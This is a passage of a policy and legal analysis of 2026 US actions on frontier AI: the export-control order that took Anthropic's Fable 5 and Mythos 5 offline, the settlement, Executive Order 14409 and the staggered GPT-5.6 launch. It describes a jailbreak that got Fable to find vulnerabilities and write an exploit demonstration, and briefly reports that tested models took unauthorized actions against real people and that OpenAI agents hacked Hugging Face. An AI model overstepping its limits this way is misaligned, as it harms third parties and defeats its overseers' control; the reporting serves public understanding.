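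Lutnick's letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026), required a license before Anthropic could export or transfer the models to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago and some of Anthropic's own engineers. The requirement did not apply to American users, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect at once, the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had warned of civil and criminal penalties. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models, as The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

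Lutnick seems to have wanted the models taken offline. A US official told Axios, for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), that Amodei called back that night after realizing the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official was right, the Commerce Department used its export control power to recall a product from Americans as well.

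### How using a model became an export

Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explain the law that the letter relies on. The legal argument for the letter has four steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of commodities, software and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations.
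2. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
3. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS inform a company that it needs a license for particular exports, if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military-intelligence users or uses in countries such as China and Russia. BIS does so in an is-informed letter.
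4. Under section 734.13(b) of the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department's earlier letters about chip sales to China named specific buyers and often came before broader, public restrictions. The June letter covered every foreigner in the world. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications require.

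Kessler said that no interagency review of the June letter took place and that the law required none. His answer may be right about is-informed letters under the regulations, but it does not settle what section 4817 requires, and Lutnick also relied on that section. Four members of Congress had asked Lutnick in June whether the department had followed section 4817's process of interagency review and public notice. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), cites section 4817(b)(2)(B) for the requirement.

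A harder problem is what exactly Anthropic was exporting. The regulations define technology as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use some other item, as a blueprint is for a machine. Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was needed. Rozenshtein compares three things that the department might have meant to control:

- The model's weights fit the definition best. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and almost nobody else.
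- Some of a model's answers might count as technology, for instance if they contained what someone needed to build an attack tool. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work.
- Access to the running model is what the order actually restricted, and it is the poorest fit.

BIS's published views conflicted with the third reading. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied widely on these opinions, and all three were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology is not a release by itself, because it reveals nothing. Fable users send prompts and receive replies without ever seeing the weights or the code.

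The department's best answer would probably be distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign labs do this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner a finished program, known as object code, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can slowly work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one. The analogy is good, but it depends on distillation staying slow and laborious too.

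In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both infer from it that legislators thought existing law did not reach that far. By itself, the bill is fairly weak evidence of the existing law's limits, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law already covers, and what one chamber believed in 2026 reveals little about what Congress meant in 2018.

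The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is more awkward for the department. It put model weights on the control list for the first time. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Even that rule covered weights, not the use of a model. A lab's lawyer who had read everything BIS published by June 11, 2026, would reasonably have concluded that letting a customer in Toronto use a model was not an export.

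Section 744.22 also concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order applied to British hospitals and Canadian programmers. Anthropic might have invoked an exception for software that its maker has already distributed widely. That argument conflicts somewhat with the argument about access, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not distributed it to them.

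Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter's text was public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." The text of the letter and the three advisory opinions support Bullock's view. A court might still have upheld the order, since judges give officials wide latitude on national security and Congress has barred most of the usual legal challenges to export controls.

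### What the jailbreak showed

Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that security teams call such code a proof of concept and often use it to understand and fix a flaw (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the same result as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon." In his letter, Lutnick cited the danger of foreign military intelligence getting hold of the models but gave no basis for it, according to News Times.

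Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders who knew the details mostly agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other labs had the same problem. The Kimi result is especially awkward for the government, because the leak gave Chinese military intelligence nothing new if it could get the same help from a Chinese model.

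The government had a better argument than the one in the letter. An administration official told Axios that other labs' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, officials should worry about what a jailbreak might get from the model next, and a gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. Comparing Fable's answers with those of weaker models does not address this argument.

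Anthropic replied that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get into the margin without coming near the abilities the classifiers exist to guard, and Anthropic says Amazon's did. Someone could have checked this by trying to push the technique further. A US official said the government did run its own tests, and Kessler told the House that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked about the analysis, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body.

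Jassy called on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday, so any tests of the jailbreak before the order must have been quick. The older worry about who was using Mythos may have mattered more. That would explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to partners Anthropic had chosen.

CAISI's conclusions are unclear. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first round of changes as not good enough. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have one gap. If CAISI did think that highly of the original safeguards, though, the case for an emergency on June 12 looks weak.

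### How the two sides settled

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Amodei spent that weekend on the phone, trying unsuccessfully to get the order reversed, while Tom Brown, a cofounder with a technical background, spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Brown and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, took on larger roles as the discussions became more technical. One source told Axios that Brown could go through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. The talks stalled on Tuesday with the controls still in place, but by Thursday, according to Politico, the two sides were working on a deal. Commerce Department teams led the technical talks, which also included the NSA, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer. The agency heads approved the changes one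 after another.

The government first eased the order on June 26, in a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, who had been without the model for two weeks. He kept the right to change the list "at any time." Fable 5 remained unavailable. The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, which makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were.

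On June 30 Lutnick wrote to Brown that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned the next day. The terms required Anthropic to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), which cites Reuters. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

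The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the classifier made the public very little safer while disrupting ordinary programmers' work.

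Anthropic also published four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will assign its own staff to work beside the government's evaluators.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify officials, and let them test the new safeguards. Officials will also see its reports on threats before publication.
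- It will set up teams for joint research on AI security and supply computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other labs toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company described these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of voluntary testing with the government. Lutnick's letter makes the arrangement less voluntary, since breaking a commitment can bring the controls back. But much of the wording is vague. It is unclear how much computing power is "significant" or how late a notice must be to count as a breach.

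### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have started drafting one, and Anthropic's proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria. The last column of the table applies these criteria to Amazon's report, using mostly Anthropic's evidence.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's finding |
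|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts considerably | Low: weaker models matched it |
| Breadth | Works only for narrow targets | Works for many kinds of attack | Probably low: several vulnerabilities, one exploit |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Unclear: a simple technique, but minor flaws |
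| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already widely known online | Unclear: Amazon reported it privately, but others might have found it |

With an agreed scale, Amazon could have sent Anthropic and Bessent a score along with its finding, and everyone would have known to check weaker models first. That check seems quick, since Anthropic had done a version of it by the evening of the order. The scale might also have addressed the government's main complaint about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness," and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. If each score came with a response deadline, a lab could point to that deadline and officials could check whether the lab had met it. So far Anthropic has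 promised an immediate response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid.

It is less clear that a scale would have prevented the order. The proposal does not settle how to weigh a low score on one criterion against a high score on another. Its scale measures what a jailbreak has already unlocked, while at least one official was more concerned with how dangerous the underlying model was. It also doesn't address which companies should have Mythos. The draft comes from the industry, so the Commerce Department would have to adopt it before a low score could protect anyone. My best guess is that a scale would shorten such disputes more often than it would prevent them.

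### A customer goes to court

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued over the order on June 23 in the federal court in Washington. Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion is an American company, but it employs Canadian developers who work from Canada, and its platform depended on Fable. It claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers law that presidents use for sanctions. It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, as TechRadar reported in *'Way out of line'*.

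Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, because ground lost in such a fast-moving market "cannot be regained after the fact." Anthropic stayed out of the case. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership in resolving the matter. That is understandable, since Anthropic was negotiating daily with the people who could lift the order and was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts.

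Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a July 31 page from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge had decided whether using a model is an export. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process."

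### The order against the six tests

No court has ruled on the government's argument that it had the authority to issue the order, but the government's own published opinions count against that argument. The government failed to publish the order, which Lutnick sent as a private letter. The public could read it only after Bloomberg published it on June 16. BIS had another quick option. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could publish a control in a holding category, known as 0Y521, once it had worked out which technical features concerned it. Every lab could then have seen what was restricted.

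Anthropic was able to answer the government before the letter arrived, but only in hurried phone calls, and it says it had received nothing in writing about the evidence. The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick, two from each party, asked whether the company had received the factual basis and a chance to fix the problem, what criteria would govern lifting the order, and who would decide. A company under an order like this needs those answers on the first day. Anthropic got a much better hearing afterwards, when engineers from both sides examined the models together, and this led to a result in less than three weeks. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government also lacks proportionate remedies for such cases. For example, officials might have required a fix within a week while Fable stayed available, or restricted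 only the cybersecurity functions.

The parties had to build a negotiation channel during the crisis. Amazon's warning went to the Treasury, the order came from Commerce, and the NSA could hold up the fix. The public knows the terms only from letters that reporters saw and from Anthropic's own announcement. OpenAI, which was in daily talks about its own next model, had no access to Anthropic's discussions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that without a common standard each lab may have to bargain alone, with less political weight to resist pressure.

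The order ended before a judge could rule on it, so it was never independently reviewed. The department could issue another order on the same legal theory at any time.

The government treated Anthropic differently from labs whose models could produce the same results. Its reason was that Mythos was more powerful, but it had published no measure of that power that other labs could use to check their own models. Labs also cannot count on the settlement lasting. Kessler told the House in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process that President Trump set up in June. Fortune (2026) called the result "essentially a licensing regime." In September Lutnick said that Anthropic was "back on the right side" with the administration. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) gave much of the credit to Brown's talks with officials, and noted that Brown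 had also praised a post by the president about data centers.

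## Voluntary review before release: Executive Order 14409 and GPT-5.6

The voluntary review Kessler had in mind built on testing agreements that labs had been signing with the Commerce Department since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, the first to sign, gave the department's standards institute access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not provide for publishing the testers' findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the institute's AI testing body, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and updated its terms with the first two labs, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. On June 24, the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement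 soon'* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work under its own agreements with labs. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published the results. Neither institute can order a lab to do anything. If testers find a dangerous flaw, they can tell the lab, which decides whether to fix the flaw, delay the model or release it anyway.

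In the summer of 2026, the British institute publicly reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests in July, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). By contrast, officials in Washington told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the president's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

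The United States had briefly required labs to report to the government. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models share their safety test results, including whether users could trick a model past its safeguards. The order covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a crude measure of danger, but one that let any lab work out in advance whether its model was covered. Although labs did not have to ask permission, many Republicans and companies called the reporting duty an overreach, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025.

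### What Trump signed on June 2

Trump's advisers disagreed about how far to go in the other direction. In early May, news outlets reported that the White House was considering government clearance of new models before release. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported that people at leading labs said they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps." *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (Axios, 2026) reported that by May 20 the draft order described a voluntary framework through which developers would tell the government about new releases. Arguments over how strict and how mandatory to make the program delayed the signing for weeks. The final text kept the program voluntary and included a disclaimer about licensing.

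Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is short, and its provisions on new models are all in section 3.

Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a lab has no right to see its model's score. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role in designing the system.

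In a policy paper released the same day, OpenAI proposed that civilian scientists at CAISI do the job instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The NSA knows more than any civilian office about how foreign spies break into networks, which is a good reason to involve it. But it is also part of the Pentagon, which was in court defending its decision to label Anthropic a security risk when Trump signed the order. A lab in that position might reasonably wonder whether the NSA would judge its next model neutrally.

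Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who will use it first. The government's access lasts up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, although news reports usually describe it as up to 30 days before public release. If a lab normally spends a month testing a model with selected customers, the government's 30 days come before that month, and the public could wait about two months in all.

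In section 3(c), Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents anyone from using section 3 as the legal basis for a license, though officials have since cited the clause as if it forbade licensing. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and ten days after the order Lutnick used one of those powers to require a license for Anthropic's exports. Section 5 also says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab that officials pressured into accepting what amounted to a license could not sue them for violating 3(c).

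### GPT-5.6 and the first twenty customers

OpenAI said in the first week of June that it would take part in the review, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). The company had already started taking part. It spent about a month showing officials what GPT-5.6 could do, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. OpenAI expected it might have to stagger the release.

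Two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the one that handles science and technology policy, went further and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On Wednesday, June 24, Altman spoke with Lutnick, who, according to a source, wanted to ensure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Altman told his staff about the limited launch that same day, The Information reported.

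The source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own figures partly support that. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. But it also reported that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not put together a working one by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical," the top level of danger in its safety policy. The government may have had a better measure, but its classified benchmark was not due until August, so OpenAI could not have known in June what score would have let it launch normally.

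The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing them. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman described officials approving access customer by customer in his memo to staff, according to Quartz (2026). The company told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names and the government gave feedback (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). These accounts could all describe one process, because the feedback was in effect an approval if OpenAI would not have gone ahead with a customer after bad feedback. OpenAI had not expected this part of the request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

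OpenAI cooperated, writing that this was the fastest way to a broad release, but it said this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept good tools from developers and people defending networks. Some of the president's allies objected more bluntly. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, now warned that limits on access would undercut the administration's own strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A lawyer for FIRE, a free-speech group, called the move a "power grab" in The National (2026).

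CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday, July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light," and OpenAI released all three versions to the public that Thursday. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release, as reported in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

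The official was legally correct, since no law required OpenAI to ask and officials had issued no order. But the statement is hard to accept as a description of the previous two weeks. OpenAI had a finished product that it wanted to sell, said publicly that it was holding back because the government had asked, and launched widely after officials told it they were satisfied.

Altman spoke warmly of the process. He told CNBC on launch day that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and others, but did not specify them, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*. He thought government testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick," and expected the next round to go more smoothly. Altman had reasons to be generous, since OpenAI would need the same officials'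 goodwill for its next model. He had also confirmed that talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI were continuing, according to Quartz (2026). Still, the process held up wide release for only 13 days after the preview, and OpenAI never had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

### Choosing who gets the strongest models

The administration continued to approve customers after GPT-5.6. On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now deciding which organizations could use the labs' most powerful models. Its approval covered the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar program. The White House again called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

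There is a decent argument for giving officials a say. An intelligence agency may know something about a customer that a lab cannot find out, as officials thought they did about one of Anthropic's Mythos partners that spring. A lab also has a commercial interest in approving customers.

But these programs give participants a considerable advantage. A bank that gets a model like Mythos early can patch its systems while a rival bank waits. The administration did not reveal how it would vet organizations for Mythos or on what grounds it would choose them, DW reported. A company left out might not know that the government had considered it, and would have no way to tell whether officials had a security concern, had not reached its name yet, or preferred a better-connected competitor.

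### The framework that companies could read but not keep

The framework Trump had ordered was due by August 1. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished on time, but it would not release the text. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Officials showed the framework to companies at the White House on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms attended, according to Nolan and to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported on the morning of the meeting that they had not seen the details. They may have seen a draft but not how officials responded to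 their comments. Nobody could scan or photograph the document at the meeting, so in September the companies were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

The table compares the order with what people briefed on the framework told reporters. Most of the details come from Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

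| Question | Executive order, June | Framework, as described in August and September |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither term clearly defined |
| Who reviews? | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
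| When? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review of versions as close to release as possible |
| How do officials protect the model? | "Appropriate" confidentiality and security terms | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Who gets it first? | Partners whom the lab and the government choose together | Not disclosed |

Nolan reads the limit on employees' access as applying to the lab's own staff, who often use a new model for months before the public does, including to build the next one. If that reading is right, a 30-day review would slow the lab's research as well as its sales. It would also give the government some control over internal use, which most earlier proposals for regulating AI did not cover.

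One source said the definition of a covered model amounts to the government telling companies that they will know one when they make one. That may work for OpenAI, whose engineers talk to CAISI regularly, but it is much less useful to a company that has never talked to CAISI.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and officials added a clause that nothing in the text should restrict such models once they are released. The exemption spares open developers a month's delay and a set of expensive security rules, but some of them are unhappy with it. They told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved," and companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. A small firm selling to hobbyists probably gains from the exemption,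 while one selling to hospitals or banks might well lose a contract because it had no way to get a review.

The exemption is also odd on security grounds, because a review before release would help most with open models, whose weights nobody can recall once they are downloaded. The most capable open models are often Chinese, and a voluntary American process was unlikely to reach them. One source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces," and that China does not care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration was more afraid of a few closed labs dominating the market than of Chinese competition. That fear would explain the exemption, but exempting open models does little about the danger that led Trump to sign the order.

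A coalition of groups from the left and the right criticized the secrecy and asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that officials had not briefed might decline to volunteer because they did not know what they would be volunteering for. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders could not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind a result. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, wanted people to be able to see and question the work.

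Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmark. If the hacking tests were published, labs could train their models to do well or badly on them, and some of the tests may contain flaws that nobody has fixed yet. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. An attacker learns nothing useful from the address where a lab should send its model, how many days a review takes, or what officials promise to do with the weights.

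### From August to December

As of September 10, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies still had no clear answer on how to approach the government, who would examine their models, or which models the framework covered. The text shown in August also had no process for publicly reporting harm a model caused before release. That gap was hard to ignore because OpenAI's agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July.

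The most informative release since then is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced on September 3 as its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. This means that with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026). If any model should count as covered, Astra should. Yet it reached the public faster than GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had rated less dangerous. Business customers in the Daybreak program got Astra on the day of the announcement, and OpenAI planned to give it to ordinary subscribers within days, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

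This has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may have given officials the model well before September, in which case the process had become as smooth as Altman predicted in July. Or officials may have pressed less hard than they did in June. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the threshold is classified and CAISI had stopped publishing its reviews. If officials were still approving Daybreak's members, as CNBC had reported, they also had some say over who got Astra first.

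The administration kept the system voluntary through the autumn. In late September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed safety commitments at the White House, and the government left them to regulate themselves, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. At the start of December 2026, a lab with a new model still relied mainly on its own contacts in Washington to learn what officials expected.

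### When a request becomes coercion

American officials may ask companies for almost anything, even forcefully, but they may not make a request that is really a threat. The Supreme Court set that limit in two cases about speech.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a commission that Rhode Island had set up to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban books, but it wrote to the state's main paperback distributor, listed titles it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done about the list. The distributor stopped selling the books, but the publishers sued. The state argued that the commission had only given advice. The Court looked at how the system worked in practice and held it unconstitutional, in part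 because nobody could contest a listing before a judge.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) updated the test. According to the complaint, Maria Vullo, a New York official, told executives at Lloyd's, one of the NRA's insurers, that she would be less interested in their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court asked whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. It treated four factors that lower courts had been weighing as useful guides, none decisive alone: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power, whether the target felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

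On *words and tone*, OpenAI would have a poor case. Nobody has reported a threat, and Altman called the talks collaborative.

*Regulatory power* is harder to assess. The two White House offices that made the request had no power of their own to block a release, and section 3(c) gave them none. But Lutnick could block one, and he discussed the model with Altman the day before the request became public. His department had forced Anthropic's models offline less than two weeks earlier.

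The evidence on whether OpenAI felt threatened is mixed. The company described its participation as voluntary, but the Center for American Progress argued that it was not truly so. A company in this position has good reason to call its participation voluntary whether or not it feels threatened.

The clearest statement about consequences came in July, after the release, when Kessler warned companies that skipped the voluntary review. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if he had told it this in June, though Anthropic's example was so recent that he may not have needed to.

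A court could find a threat on these facts, though it would have to infer one. The larger obstacle is that both precedents protect speech against officials who wanted to suppress particular views. The officials who called OpenAI were worried about hacking, and nothing suggests they cared what GPT-5.6 said about politics. Some appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, so OpenAI could argue that holding back a model suppresses expression. Even then, a judge would probably see a security measure with a side effect on speech, which the government can justify more easily than censorship.

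Other legal routes look no better. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets companies challenge only final agency action, and a request with no legal consequences does not usually qualify. A customer left off the list, rather than OpenAI, might sue the government, as the publishers did in *Bantam Books*. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by social media users who blamed officials for the removal of their posts, because they could not show that the platforms had acted on the government's wishes rather than their own. A customer denied access could show this more easily, since OpenAI announced that it was limiting access at the government's request. But the customer would still have to show that the government had violated one of its rights, and there is no general right to buy a particular company's software.

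The request was probably lawful, or at least very hard to challenge, but it looks coercive in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Voluntary review and the six tests

Officials were free to ask OpenAI to wait, but Executive Order 14409 gave them no authority to require it. Section 3(b) provides for labs and officials to choose early partners together. It does not describe a customer list that the government must approve.

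The worst failure is in *publication*. The order appeared in the Federal Register within three days, but the threshold is classified, the framework is secret, and GPT-5.6 went through the process before either existed. The government hid its rules, as Fuller's King Rex did, but it also showed them to the largest AI labs first.

OpenAI did much better than Anthropic on *hearing and reasons*. It spent a month before the launch explaining its model, its engineers could answer officials' questions in person, and it knew roughly what worried them. The customers who waited had no chance to make their case to officials.

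There was a *negotiation channel*, but it involved at least five offices: the two in the White House that made the request, Lutnick's, Bessent's, and CAISI, which did the testing. In September, companies still did not know which office to call first. There is no public record of what OpenAI agreed to change, so the next lab cannot learn from those changes.

OpenAI had no access to independent review. The order creates no enforceable rights, and the White House insists that it never grants permission, which would also leave OpenAI with no official decision to appeal.

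On *equal and lasting application*, officials did limit the strongest models of both leading American labs that June, which weakens the suspicion that they were only punishing Anthropic. But they sent one lab a request and the other an order, and the August framework exempts open models however capable they are. The next president could also end this arrangement with a signature, as Trump ended Biden's reporting duty, or keep it and quietly change the threshold.

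## Reporting incidents to a government that can also punish them

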